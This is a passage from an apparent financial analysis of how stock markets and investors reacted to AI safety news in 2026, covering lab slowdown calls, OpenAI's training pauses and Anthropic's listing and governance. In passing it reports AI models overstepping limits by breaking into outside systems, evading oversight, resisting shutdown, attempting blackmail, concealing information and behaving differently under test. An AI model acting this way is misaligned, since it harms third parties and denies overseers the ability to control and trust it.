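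Some large investors bought more shares in the labs' backers after these disclosures. In mid-August, Brian Barbetta of Wellington Management, which manages about $1.3 trillion, told Masoni that his firm had recently increased its holdings in many of the biggest cloud companies, a group that includes Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Wellington may have judged the accidents to be minor, or less important than the growth in cloud revenue.

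The August pause is difficult to study because OpenAI announced it late. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes the company as saying on 18 August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Stephan and Kurschat (2026), in *KI-Euphorie bekommt Dämpfer*, date the start of the two-week pause to the end of July. If they are right, OpenAI slowed its training for a time before investors heard about it.

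The chip index puts an upper limit on the reaction once the news was out. Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown* (2026) reports that 14 September was the index's worst day since July, so the index fell by less than that day's 5.9% on every trading day in August and early September, including the days after OpenAI's announcement and Coxon's resignation. It could still have fallen by 2% or 3% after either event.

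Coxon resigned during a bad period for shares, so it is easy to overstate his warning's effect on the market. In the week before the slowdown calls, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies had its biggest weekly fall since March. reporter.gr's *Wall Street* links that fall to oil, which had risen above $100 a barrel in the United States for the first time since May. Software companies' shares were also falling at about the time a researcher warned that AI could kill everyone, but according to The Business Times' *US stocks*, investors were selling because they worried that AI would be good enough at ordinary office work for AI companies to compete with software companies.

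### Monday 14 September

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon agreed with it. Altman also told *Fortune* that this was an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public, and ruled out a listing in 2026. The essay and Altman's remarks about the listing both came out while markets were closed for the weekend.

Asian markets opened first. SoftBank, which owns about 13% of OpenAI according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, fell by as much as 13.2% in Tokyo and closed 10.7% lower. Antena 3 also relays a Financial Times report in which Wee Khoon Chong, a strategist at the bank BNY, calls Amodei's announcement the supreme shock for the sector. South Korea's main index lost 3.3%, mostly because of the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix. In Europe, the chip-equipment maker ASML was down about 6% by the time New York opened.

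Many reports on 14 September quoted prices from the first hours of trading in New York, and some of those prices had changed considerably by the close. The early figures below come mainly from *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (Reuters, 2026), *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (The Straits Times) and *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). The closing figures for individual chip makers come from *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026).

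| | Early trading | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −1.2% to −1.7% | about −0.6% |
| SOX chip index | −5.1% to −6% | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | −3.5% to −3.6% | −3.4% |
| AMD | −5.6% | −4.4% |
| Marvell | −5% to −6% | −7.3% |
| Meta | −1.4%, later +1.4% | +2% or more |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | +2% or more |

The Nasdaq 100's closing figure is approximate. It comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks surge Monday as chip names take a beating* (2026), whose S&P 500 figure differs slightly from the official one.

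The broad market recovered much of its early loss, but chip shares did not. RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) attributes most of the market's moves that day to oil, which rose nearly 5% in the morning and then lost more than half of that gain. If oil had also caused the fall in chip shares, they should have recovered with the rest of the market, but the SOX index closed at its lowest level in well over a month.

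Other suppliers to data centres fell too. ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026) reports that at 10 a.m. GE Vernova, which makes equipment for power stations, was down 8%, and Constellation Energy, an electricity company, was down 5.4%. At that point more S&P 500 companies were rising than falling.

Software companies that had suffered from fear of AI competitors gained, as theory predicts when their competitors slow down. The tax-software company Intuit was up 5.6%, and an index of American software shares closed 3.3% higher. Cybersecurity companies gained more. APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) reports gains of 12% to 14% for CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta.

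### What analysts feared

The analysts quoted that day talked mostly about spending. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers told Reuters that a rethink of AI spending would affect the whole economy, because "we've been running hot based on AI spending". Ipek Ozkardeskaya of the bank Swissquote asked who would pay for the infrastructure if the race slowed. Data-centre companies would still owe money on their leases, debts and power contracts even if they earned less than planned.

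Timothy Arcuri, who follows chip makers for the bank UBS, called the labs' statements a new and considerable risk for the industry. He did not expect a drastic slowdown, because leading labs had recently launched large infrastructure projects. But chip makers' share prices already reflected a very favourable outcome, so even a small chance of a slowdown could lower them.

The companies that buy most of the chips stood to save money if AI progress slowed. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that Microsoft, Amazon and Google could then "just digest what they have" by adding no more data centres and collecting revenue from those they had already built. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow rose sharply.

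Masoni's August article cites a Reuters estimate that the biggest cloud companies' yearly operating cash flow would rise by about $340 billion from 2025 to 2027, while their yearly capital spending would rise by about $534 billion. That would leave about $194 billion a year less for shareholders. If the companies cut the planned increase in spending by 36%, they would avoid that fall, but their suppliers would lose $194 billion of yearly orders. This calculation ignores any revenue the unbuilt data centres would have earned, but it explains why the same news could raise Microsoft's share price and lower Nvidia's. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said that lower capital spending was in a way exactly what the market wanted.

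Several analysts doubted that there would be a slowdown. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis told the L.A. Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*) that there would be no "material slowdown", because a pause affects the training of future models while existing ones keep serving customers. Models need computing power for every answer, so chip makers would keep much of their business.

Suppose, for illustration, that training accounts for 40% of Nvidia's sales and every lab halves its training for six months. Nvidia would lose 10% of one year's earnings. If its shares cost 30 times its yearly earnings, that loss is worth about 0.3% of the share price. Nvidia's abnormal return on 14 September was about −2.4%, roughly seven times as large, assuming the same β of 2 as for the DeepSeek sell-off. Investors must have been considering a longer or broader slowdown, or selling for other reasons.

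Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies holding back while their rivals pushed on. Luria noted that the labs had not announced a moratorium on training and said that "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". The analyst Dan Ives expected Meta and other developers to use any pause to catch up. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery" that covered for slowing growth. If Burry was right, slowing growth gave chip investors a reason to sell, even though neither the danger nor the voluntary slowdown was real.

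### Other causes on 14 September

Rising bond yields are the most obvious alternative explanation. The yield on ten-year Treasuries passed 5% that day for the first time since 2023, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at about 90%. Higher yields can hurt fast-growing technology companies more than most. But the ten-year yield ended the day almost unchanged, at just under 5%, and higher yields don't explain why software shares rose while chip shares fell.

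SoftBank's loss is harder to interpret because Altman had both backed a slowdown and postponed the listing. If OpenAI made up half of SoftBank's value, SoftBank's 10.7% fall would mean that traders had cut their estimate of OpenAI's value by about 21%. If SoftBank had also planned to sell its whole stake at the listing, a one-year delay would cost it about 11% of the stake's value at a 12% discount rate, or about 5% of SoftBank's value. On these assumptions, the delay could explain at most half of the fall. But both OpenAI's share of SoftBank's value and the length of the delay are guesses, so the fall is weak evidence for either fear or slower growth.

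Chinese labs' shares fell as well, though they should have gained if investors had expected only American labs to slow down. Z.AI, called Zhipu in the account of Kimi K3, lost 7.4% in Hong Kong, and MiniMax lost 6.1%. Analysts blamed part of Z.AI's fall on its decision that weekend to raise about $5 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds. These reports include no company-specific reason for MiniMax's fall, so investors may have been selling anything connected with AI, or may have expected Chinese labs to slow down too.

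Profit-taking probably made the losses worse. By mid-August the SOX index had gained about 75% and the main share indices in South Korea and Taiwan about 60% since the start of the year, so many investors were probably looking for a reason to sell.

### Recovery within two weeks

Stephan and Kurschat report that investors returned to AI shares about a week later, encouraged by the popularity of Meta's AI assistant, Muse. The Nasdaq Composite fell from about 26,333 before the slowdown calls to 26,186 on 14 September, then recovered to about 27,069 by 25 September, nearly 3% above its starting level. It rose even though long-term bond yields kept climbing.

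These figures describe the broad market, and chip makers may have recovered more slowly. The episode probably cost few companies much money, since a company planning to sell shares on 14 September could have waited eleven days and received a better price.

### Did investors believe the danger?

Someone who believes the investor-fear hypothesis might reply that investors sold on 14 September because the slowdown call, the most convincing warning of the summer, had made the danger credible. They could argue that the head of a lab who asks his own industry to slow down, against his apparent financial interest, is more credible than an anonymous critic or even a resigning employee.

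The rise in cybersecurity shares supports the reply. Palo Alto Networks gained ten percentage points more than the software index, which suggests that investors expected companies to spend more on defenses against AI agents. Investors would have been unlikely to expect that if they thought all the warnings were empty. Asianet Newsable's *ZS, CRWD, PANW Stock In Focus* attributes the rally to the labs' warnings and describes investors moving money out of chip makers and the largest cloud companies. The second claim does not match Monday's prices, since Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all gained.

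Those gains count against the reply, because Alphabet and Microsoft both have large interests in frontier labs. If investors had expected dangerous models to bring the labs lawsuits, restrictions or lost customers, shares in both companies should have fallen. A general fear of catastrophe does not fit either, since it should have hurt most shares and might have lifted gold-mining shares. Gold-mining shares fell that day, while many ordinary companies gained.

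Investors may have believed the danger was limited to more hacking, and seen that as an opportunity for one industry and a threat to another. That belief moved money from one group of technology companies to another, which is not the pressure on AI developers that the investor-fear hypothesis requires.

The events in September also happened in a different order from the one in the hypothesis, in which investors become afraid and then labs slow down. The labs talked about slowing down first, and then chip shares fell. Even if fear of AI caused part of that fall, the people who lost money owned shares in companies that profit from a fast pace, so the fall gave them a reason to oppose the slowdown.

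Several kinds of evidence would help to separate danger from slowdown:

- An accident followed by a firm promise to keep spending: if chip shares fell anyway, fear of danger would be the likelier cause.
- A slowdown with a harmless cause, such as a shortage of electricity: if chip shares fell as far as they did on 14 September, fear of AI would be unnecessary to explain that day.
- Analysts' forecasts and option prices: Ceccarelli and Wang's method of comparing the two could show whether investors expected Nvidia to sell less or feared a rare disaster.
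- Prices for the labs themselves: these would show whether one lab lost value or all of them did.

Nobody seems to have run these tests for September. The second OpenAI pause is the closest thing to a natural experiment for one of them, because it combined a new safety failure with an actual halt in training.

### OpenAI's second pause and Monday 28 September

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI said it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Stephan and Kurschat attribute the pause to a different incident, in which an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached an outside chatbot during a training run. On Monday, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model,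 GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests suggested that the model could evade human oversight.

A leading lab had stopped training and had found signs that one of its models might escape supervision, which was more concrete than anything in Amodei's essay. If credible danger had caused the losses of 14 September, there was good reason to expect AI shares to fall again.

Before the New York market opened, AMD was down 2.7%, Intel 3.9% and Meta 3.2%, and Stephan and Kurschat attribute the losses to OpenAI's pause. Samsung and SK Hynix had already fallen in Asia. But Nvidia closed 1.7% higher. Chip shares as a group ended lower, as did shares in most other industries, and Meta's loss grew to 4.8%.

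The closing reports explain the day differently from the early ones. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields, oil prices jump* (2026) attributes the losses to the rise in yields and oil prices after President Trump rejected an Iranian proposal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The ten-year yield reached its highest level since 2007. RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Move To The Downside As Treasury Yields Extend Surge* (2026) gives much the same explanation. Xinhua links Meta's fall to news that Meta had hired the head of the database company MongoDB to sell AI to businesses. That news also hurt Salesforce and other software companies, which suggests investors were thinking about competition.

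Nvidia had good news of its own, so its gain does not prove that investors ignored the pause. Its board had authorised another $150 billion of share buybacks, and The Information had reported that China might let companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance buy a new Nvidia chip. Stephan and Kurschat list this report among the day's burdens because such purchases could hold back China's own chip industry, but it should have been good news for Nvidia. Without the buyback and the report, Nvidia's shares might have fallen.

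Cybersecurity shares rose again, though much less than two weeks earlier. Asianet Newsable's *PANW, CRWD, ZS Lead Nasdaq-100 Gains* (2026) mentions the safety incidents but also a new Nvidia project for controlling AI agents, in which CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are partners. These shares were already close to record highs, so investors may have priced in further break-ins.

The comparison between the two Mondays favours the slowdown explanation, but not decisively. When only one lab pauses, chip makers can sell to its rivals, so theory predicts a smaller loss than when every lab talks about slowing down. Investors had also just seen AI shares recover from a similar scare. Over the weekend, Trump had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", which made a compulsory slowdown less likely.

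### The White House accord

On Tuesday 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord set no limit on the pace of development, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Share prices hardly reacted. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Finish Choppy Trading Day Modestly Lower* (2026) describes a day when the main indices moved back and forth around the previous close. Most American shares fell on Wednesday, 30 September, but ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/30/2026* (2026) links the fall to the strength of the economy, which can keep interest rates high.

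The lack of a reaction may mean that investors expected something like the accord, since Trump had rejected stronger measures several times that month, or that they thought a promise without penalties would change little. If they had feared strict regulation, a voluntary agreement should have raised chip shares. The promise of audits might also have raised the value of the labs' backers if investors had wanted the labs to become safer.

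### Training, policy and spending afterwards

OpenAI's first training pause ended before the September calls for a slowdown. When it began the second, OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. It gave safety reasons for both pauses. OpenAI had no public shareholders, and no report of either pause mentions an investor asking for it. Anthropic's promise to accept independent monitors, which OpenAI said it would match, also came before trading opened on 14 September.

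National policy moved towards more cooperation but not towards a compulsory slowdown. The United States and China agreed in September to share information about AI dangers. In *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, Ma (2026) quotes economists at Oxford Economics who expected any federal law on AI to develop gradually, even if the Democrats won control of Congress in November. They thought a nationwide pause on new data centres was unlikely and expected state and local governments to have more influence.

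Six weeks after investors' reaction on 14 September, the largest technology companies had not cut their spending plans. By the end of October, analysts projected that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Meta planned to raise $95 billion by selling new shares, and Microsoft had just borrowed $25 billion.

By then investors had become more worried about too much spending. On Thursday 29 October Alphabet's shares fell about 12%, their worst day on record, after the company reported that it was spending more cash than it took in and would keep investing heavily. The shares had risen, by much less, when the labs talked of slowing down. The quarterly results contained other news too, but both reactions are what one would expect if shareholders wanted the company to spend less on data centres.

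Some people on Wall Street hoped for a slower pace for financial reasons that don't depend on AI being dangerous. The market strategist Ed Yardeni argued that shortages of money and electricity, and political opposition to data centres, would make the AI boom last longer by preventing waste, though he expected the biggest companies to keep their access to finance and maintain their spending. Oxford Economics argued that fewer orders for chips would ease inflation.

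Smaller companies that rent out computing power were in a weaker position, because lenders were charging them much more. Shares in such companies were still falling on Monday 2 November, when NDTV Profit's *Big Tech Bounces, But AI Infrastructure Stocks Keep Sinking; Oracle Down 5%* reported that Oracle's shares had fallen 49% over the previous year. Costlier loans and lower share prices could slow the construction of data centres and therefore the labs that rent them, but investors were selling because they doubted that the spending would pay off.

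## Funding rounds and the Anthropic stock-market listing

Funding rounds and listings show that investors kept putting money into frontier labs over several years, even when falling share prices showed that they were alarmed for a day or a week. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026. In November it completed the largest stock-market listing on record, after telling buyers that advanced AI might pose existential risks to humanity.

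### Valuations and revenue

A private company's valuation is the price per share in its latest deal multiplied by the number of shares. The table's figures for Anthropic come from Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* and, for the listing, Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. OpenAI's October 2025 valuation comes from Forbes Ukraine's *Розробник Claude готується до IPO раніше за OpenAI*, and its earlier valuations come from press reports at the time.

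| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Safety news before the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $86bn | | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days |
| October 2024 | $157bn | | Anthropic loosens its safety policy |
| March 2025 | $300bn | $61.5bn | In tests, Claude 4 attempts blackmail and OpenAI models sabotage a shutdown mechanism |
| September and October 2025 | $500bn | $183bn | A rating group lowers Anthropic's safety grade |
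| November 2025 | | $350bn | xAI's Grok makes sexualised images of real people |
| February 2026 | | $380bn | Anthropic drops its promise to pause, then restricts its Mythos model |
| May 2026 | about $852bn | $965bn | Agents break into outside systems; lab heads call for a slower pace; OpenAI pauses training twice |
| 19 November 2026 | | about $1,750bn | |

Some critics think these valuations explain Anthropic's safety decisions. The blogger itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, points out that as Anthropic's valuation rose, it weakened its scaling policy, which sets the safeguards it needs before developing more capable models. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical thresholds with looser descriptions, and in February 2026 it removed its commitment to pause. But this sequence does not show that investors asked for looser rules, because Anthropic's valuation rose at every round, and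 a stricter policy would also have come at a higher valuation than the last.

SaferAI's ratings are better evidence of investor indifference. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The grades were public, and Anthropic's valuation rose by more than $900 billion while they were in place.

Anthropic's rising valuation does not prove that investors ignored danger, because its revenue grew faster. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) puts annualised revenue at $1.4 billion in March 2025, and AllMind puts it at $47 billion by May 2026. Revenue grew about 34-fold over that period and the valuation about 16-fold, so the valuation fell from 44 times annualised revenue to about 20.5 times.

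That decline could be a sign of growing fear, but it would probably have happened anyway. Investors pay more for a dollar of revenue when they expect revenue to grow quickly, and no company can grow 34-fold every 14 months for long. The table shows Anthropic's valuation rising 28-fold from March 2025, but investors could still have made a large allowance for danger. If they had put the chance of Anthropic's ruin at 10% when they valued it at $1,750 billion, they would have valued it at about $1,940 billion without that risk.

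Anthropic's debt is a slightly better guide, because a lender gains little from fast growth and loses a lot if the company fails. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says its junior debt yielded about 8.5% when ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5%. If Anthropic repaid nothing after a default, a lender would do equally well from either when

1.085 × (1 − p) = 1.05

where p is the yearly chance of default, about 3.2%. That figure has to cover all the ordinary ways a young company can fail, and lenders want some reward for bearing risk, so it leaves little room for a ruinous accident. It is no guide to the chance of extinction, after which, as thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically.

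xAI's funding round in January 2026 looks like a case of investors ignoring a scandal as it happened. On 6 January the company announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. Users of the social network X had spent the previous days getting Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and children. But newspapers had reported on talks about the round in November, so many of the investors had probably agreed to terms before the scandal began, and the British regulator Ofcom opened its formal investigation only on 12 January. The round therefore shows at most that the first days of a scandal did not stop a deal that was nearly done.

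Investors also had less power over Anthropic by 2026 than its fundraising suggests. At the end of June it still held about $132 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic could therefore have kept training models for some time without new investment.

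### The warnings in the filing

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recounts that within days the company suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, if other developers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Reuters obtained a draft in September, and Anthropic published the filing on 26 October.

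Published counts of the risk pages in Anthropic's filing differ, mainly because they cover different versions. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* gives about 80 of 261 pages for the September draft, which described the business in only 48 pages. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* both give 93 of 335 for the October filing. NDTV Profit counted 97 on 18 November without naming the version. Anthropic had added text on AI safety in an amendment in early November, which may account for the extra pages. SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had about 38 risk pages in the filing for its June listing.

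Most of the coverage quoted Anthropic's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reprints the full sentence, which is more guarded. In it, Anthropic attributes the concern to people inside and outside the company and applies it to advanced AI that lacks appropriate safeguards. thezvi complains that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

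Anthropic was more direct about what its models had already done, reporting that in tests they had tried to resist shutdown, concealed or manipulated information, and shown "behavior resembling blackmail". Some models behaved differently when they seemed to recognise a test, which Anthropic says significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. It also warned that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to someone building a chemical or biological weapon.

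In July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. It later warned in its IPO filing that models might gain access to third parties' systems against a user's intentions. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously.

Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any lab's model could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business. If Anthropic is right, investors can't avoid this risk by spreading their money across several labs, which strengthens the case for a tail-risk premium.

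Anthropic also warned investors about the cost of caution:

- It had limited the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking skills, and may have given up revenue by doing so.
- It had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).
- Its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities in future.
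- Its governance could produce decisions that lower the value of the shares on sale, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports.

The September draft called Anthropic's safety work "resource-intensive" but did not tell investors how much the company spends on it. Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July.

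### Demand for the shares

On the fourth day of Anthropic's meetings with investors, orders were about six times the number of shares on offer. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold 980 million at $83 and raised $81.3 billion. On Thursday 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, up 17% from the offer price.

The market value of $1.75 trillion at that close includes shares not yet issued, such as those that employees can still claim through options. This "fully diluted" count is about 18 billion shares. Counting only issued shares makes the market value roughly a quarter lower.

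Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains* reports that final orders reached seven times the supply and that more than half of the institutions that bid got nothing. Those numbers overstate demand, because a fund that wants $100 million of shares and expects to receive a seventh of its order will order $700 million. If every fund did this, orders would be seven times the supply even though real demand only matched it. The first day's trading is better evidence of demand, since people who had received no shares were willing to pay well over $83 for them.

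Relatively few enthusiasts can set such a price. Anthropic sold about 5% of the company, and investors who thought it too dangerous to own stayed away. Index funds don't consider danger, since they buy whatever is in the index they track. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) cites an estimate that these funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, presumably of those available to trade. Other investors may have bought early to sell to them.

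Securities law requires companies to disclose what could go wrong, and shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out. Jay Ritter, an expert on listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Strong demand despite Anthropic's 93 pages of risks therefore does not mean that investors read about the danger and dismissed it. Anthropic also may not have chosen all of the wording. The regulator's staff can ask a company to expand its discussion of risks during the confidential review, and The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) counts five confidential amendments before the public filing.

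The warning was also already public by November. Dario Amodei had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction in 2023, and newspapers had published the key phrase from the prospectus in September. The listing is therefore a poor test of how investors react to a new danger. It does show that investors who could easily have known about the danger supplied more than $100 billion, including $26 billion from a private share sale. Part of that money went to existing shareholders selling their shares.

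An investor might have worried about the danger and bought shares anyway. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that the more immediate question was how misbehaving models would affect Anthropic's ability to grow. Concern about growth is a reason to pay less for the shares, and perhaps to want better safeguards, but hardly a reason to want slower growth.

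The loudest objections to the sale came from people in politics. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks needed more scrutiny before they became tied to public markets. The investor David Sacks, an ally of President Trump, demanded a pause in the listing after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about its safety. Sacks had long accused the company of exploiting fear for political advantage, so his demand is weak evidence of fear among investors.

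### Who decides when safety costs money

People who bought shares on 19 November gained very little power over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three limits on ordinary shareholders' influence over the company's decisions.

| Barrier | Effect | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must balance shareholders' returns with the interests of people the company affects and with its public purpose | Directors may strike the balance in favour of profit |
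| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake elect a majority of the board | The founders and other voters can dissolve the trust |
| Founders' special share | Seven founders cast 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters | Four of the seven can decide the vote; the share lapses after enough founders leave |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three seats. The trust cannot itself dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could choose directors who would. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders held between 241 million and 245 million ordinary shares each in September. Their combined financial stake is roughly 9% of the company, but they have more than half of the ordinary votes.

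Investors seem to have had more formal power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, October 2026) described a board on which holders of preferred shares, the kind venture investors buy, elected one director. After the listing, public shareholders cannot win any seat without the founders' support. Anthropic tells them in the filing that they cannot change the result of an ordinary vote "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Large partners such as Google and Amazon hold shares that generally have no vote.

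This structure was meant to stop shareholders from pushing Anthropic to take risks for profit, but it equally restrains shareholders who want more caution. If a pension fund concluded that Anthropic's next model was too dangerous to train, it could write to the directors or sell its shares, but it could not outvote anyone. The third step of the investor-fear hypothesis, in which alarmed investors press managers to change course, therefore fails here.

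People inside the company could undo the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that dissolving it would require approval from all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders. On thezvi's reading, the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. Employees receive a special class of shares that carry votes on a few matters, allocated almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. loops notes that outsiders cannot check all the conditions because the trust agreement is not public.

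Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the trust's directors wanted to hold a model back for a few months of extra tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise them. Employees would have a financial reason to do so. The 5,300 of them hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, about $44 million each on average, and non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. OpenAI's employees were also expecting a share sale when they helped to reverse their board's decision in 2023.

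Anthropic's arrangement has one clear advantage over OpenAI's in 2023, because the people with the most votes also run the company. A safety decision the founders supported would face no rival centre of power, but a decision they opposed might fail much as the OpenAI board's did. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their motive to protect the share price, though the promise is voluntary, according to the Los Angeles Times.

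After enough founders leave, their special share will lapse. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, which makes it harder for outsiders to replace the directors quickly. The trust would become the main power in the company. thezvi considers the trust well suited to ordinary corporate governance but not specialized in AI safety. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. At the time of the filing, the board's safety committee consisted of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

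### Amodei's promise to pace development

Before ringing the opening bell on 19 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident they are safe and under human control. He said the company would not give in to business or political pressure, and that the money from the listing strengthened its resolve.

That promise is broader than the one in the filing. As thezvi reads the October version, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic also told investors that it planned to use AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. The later amendment may have changed some of this wording, but a shareholder who relied on the October filing would have expected Anthropic to keep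 up with its competitors.

The two versions are compatible if pacing means something fairly modest. In a television interview the same day, Amodei compared AI development to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. He said Anthropic might drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain to build the model properly. At 90, Anthropic would still be moving 50% faster than before. The evaluation group METR had recently found that Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

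The safety campaigner Max Tegmark accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning about self-improving AI in public while racing towards it in private and presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post about Anthropic's ethics, reports finding no clear account of how the company would ever decide to stop. In the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Michael Hiltzik objects that shareholders must take it on faith that the founders will do the right thing.

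Anthropic's conduct offers some support for Amodei. It held Mythos back in April and kept it restricted to selected partners even after releasing a related model with extra safeguards in June. It also lost its standing with the Pentagon because it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance in the United States. But all of this happened before the listing, and Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that Anthropic delayed Mythos when its leaders felt they were ahead of their competitors.

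Delaying a model will become more expensive for Anthropic. Its computing suppliers have no votes in the company, but its commitments to them put it under pressure to keep selling. Anthropic's contractual obligations, mostly for computing, came to $895.4 billion in November. Its agreements with SpaceX's AI business will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. If Anthropic delayed a model for six months, it would owe SpaceX about $19 billion over that period, though it could use the computers for other work.

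### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI had also filed confidentially in June for a listing. In September, Altman decided that a 2026 listing would be ill-advised, which the Los Angeles Times connects with mounting safety risks. In the same week, Amodei called for slower development and went ahead with Anthropic's listing.

Altman's decision is the closest thing in 2026 to a lab giving up investors' money because of danger, but no investor is known to have asked for it. OpenAI could still raise money privately, and staying private meant it didn't have to publish a list of risks or answer to shareholders every quarter during a crisis. A lab that expects to stop training at short notice also has good reason to avoid having its shares priced daily.

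OpenAI's finances may also have influenced its decision to postpone its listing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reports that put OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion. Had both companies listed in the same season, investors would have been comparing two similar businesses, and OpenAI would have been the less attractive one. Altman may have been sincere in citing safety, but the postponement was also convenient. OpenAI has since indicated that it may list in 2027.

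### The first days of trading

By 24 November no safety incident or pause at Anthropic had tested its new share price. The only news about pacing was Amodei's promise, made just before trading began. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, so the promise evidently did not deter buyers. But he had said much the same in September, so it probably surprised few people. The shares then fell 13% by the close, as often happens when early excitement fades.

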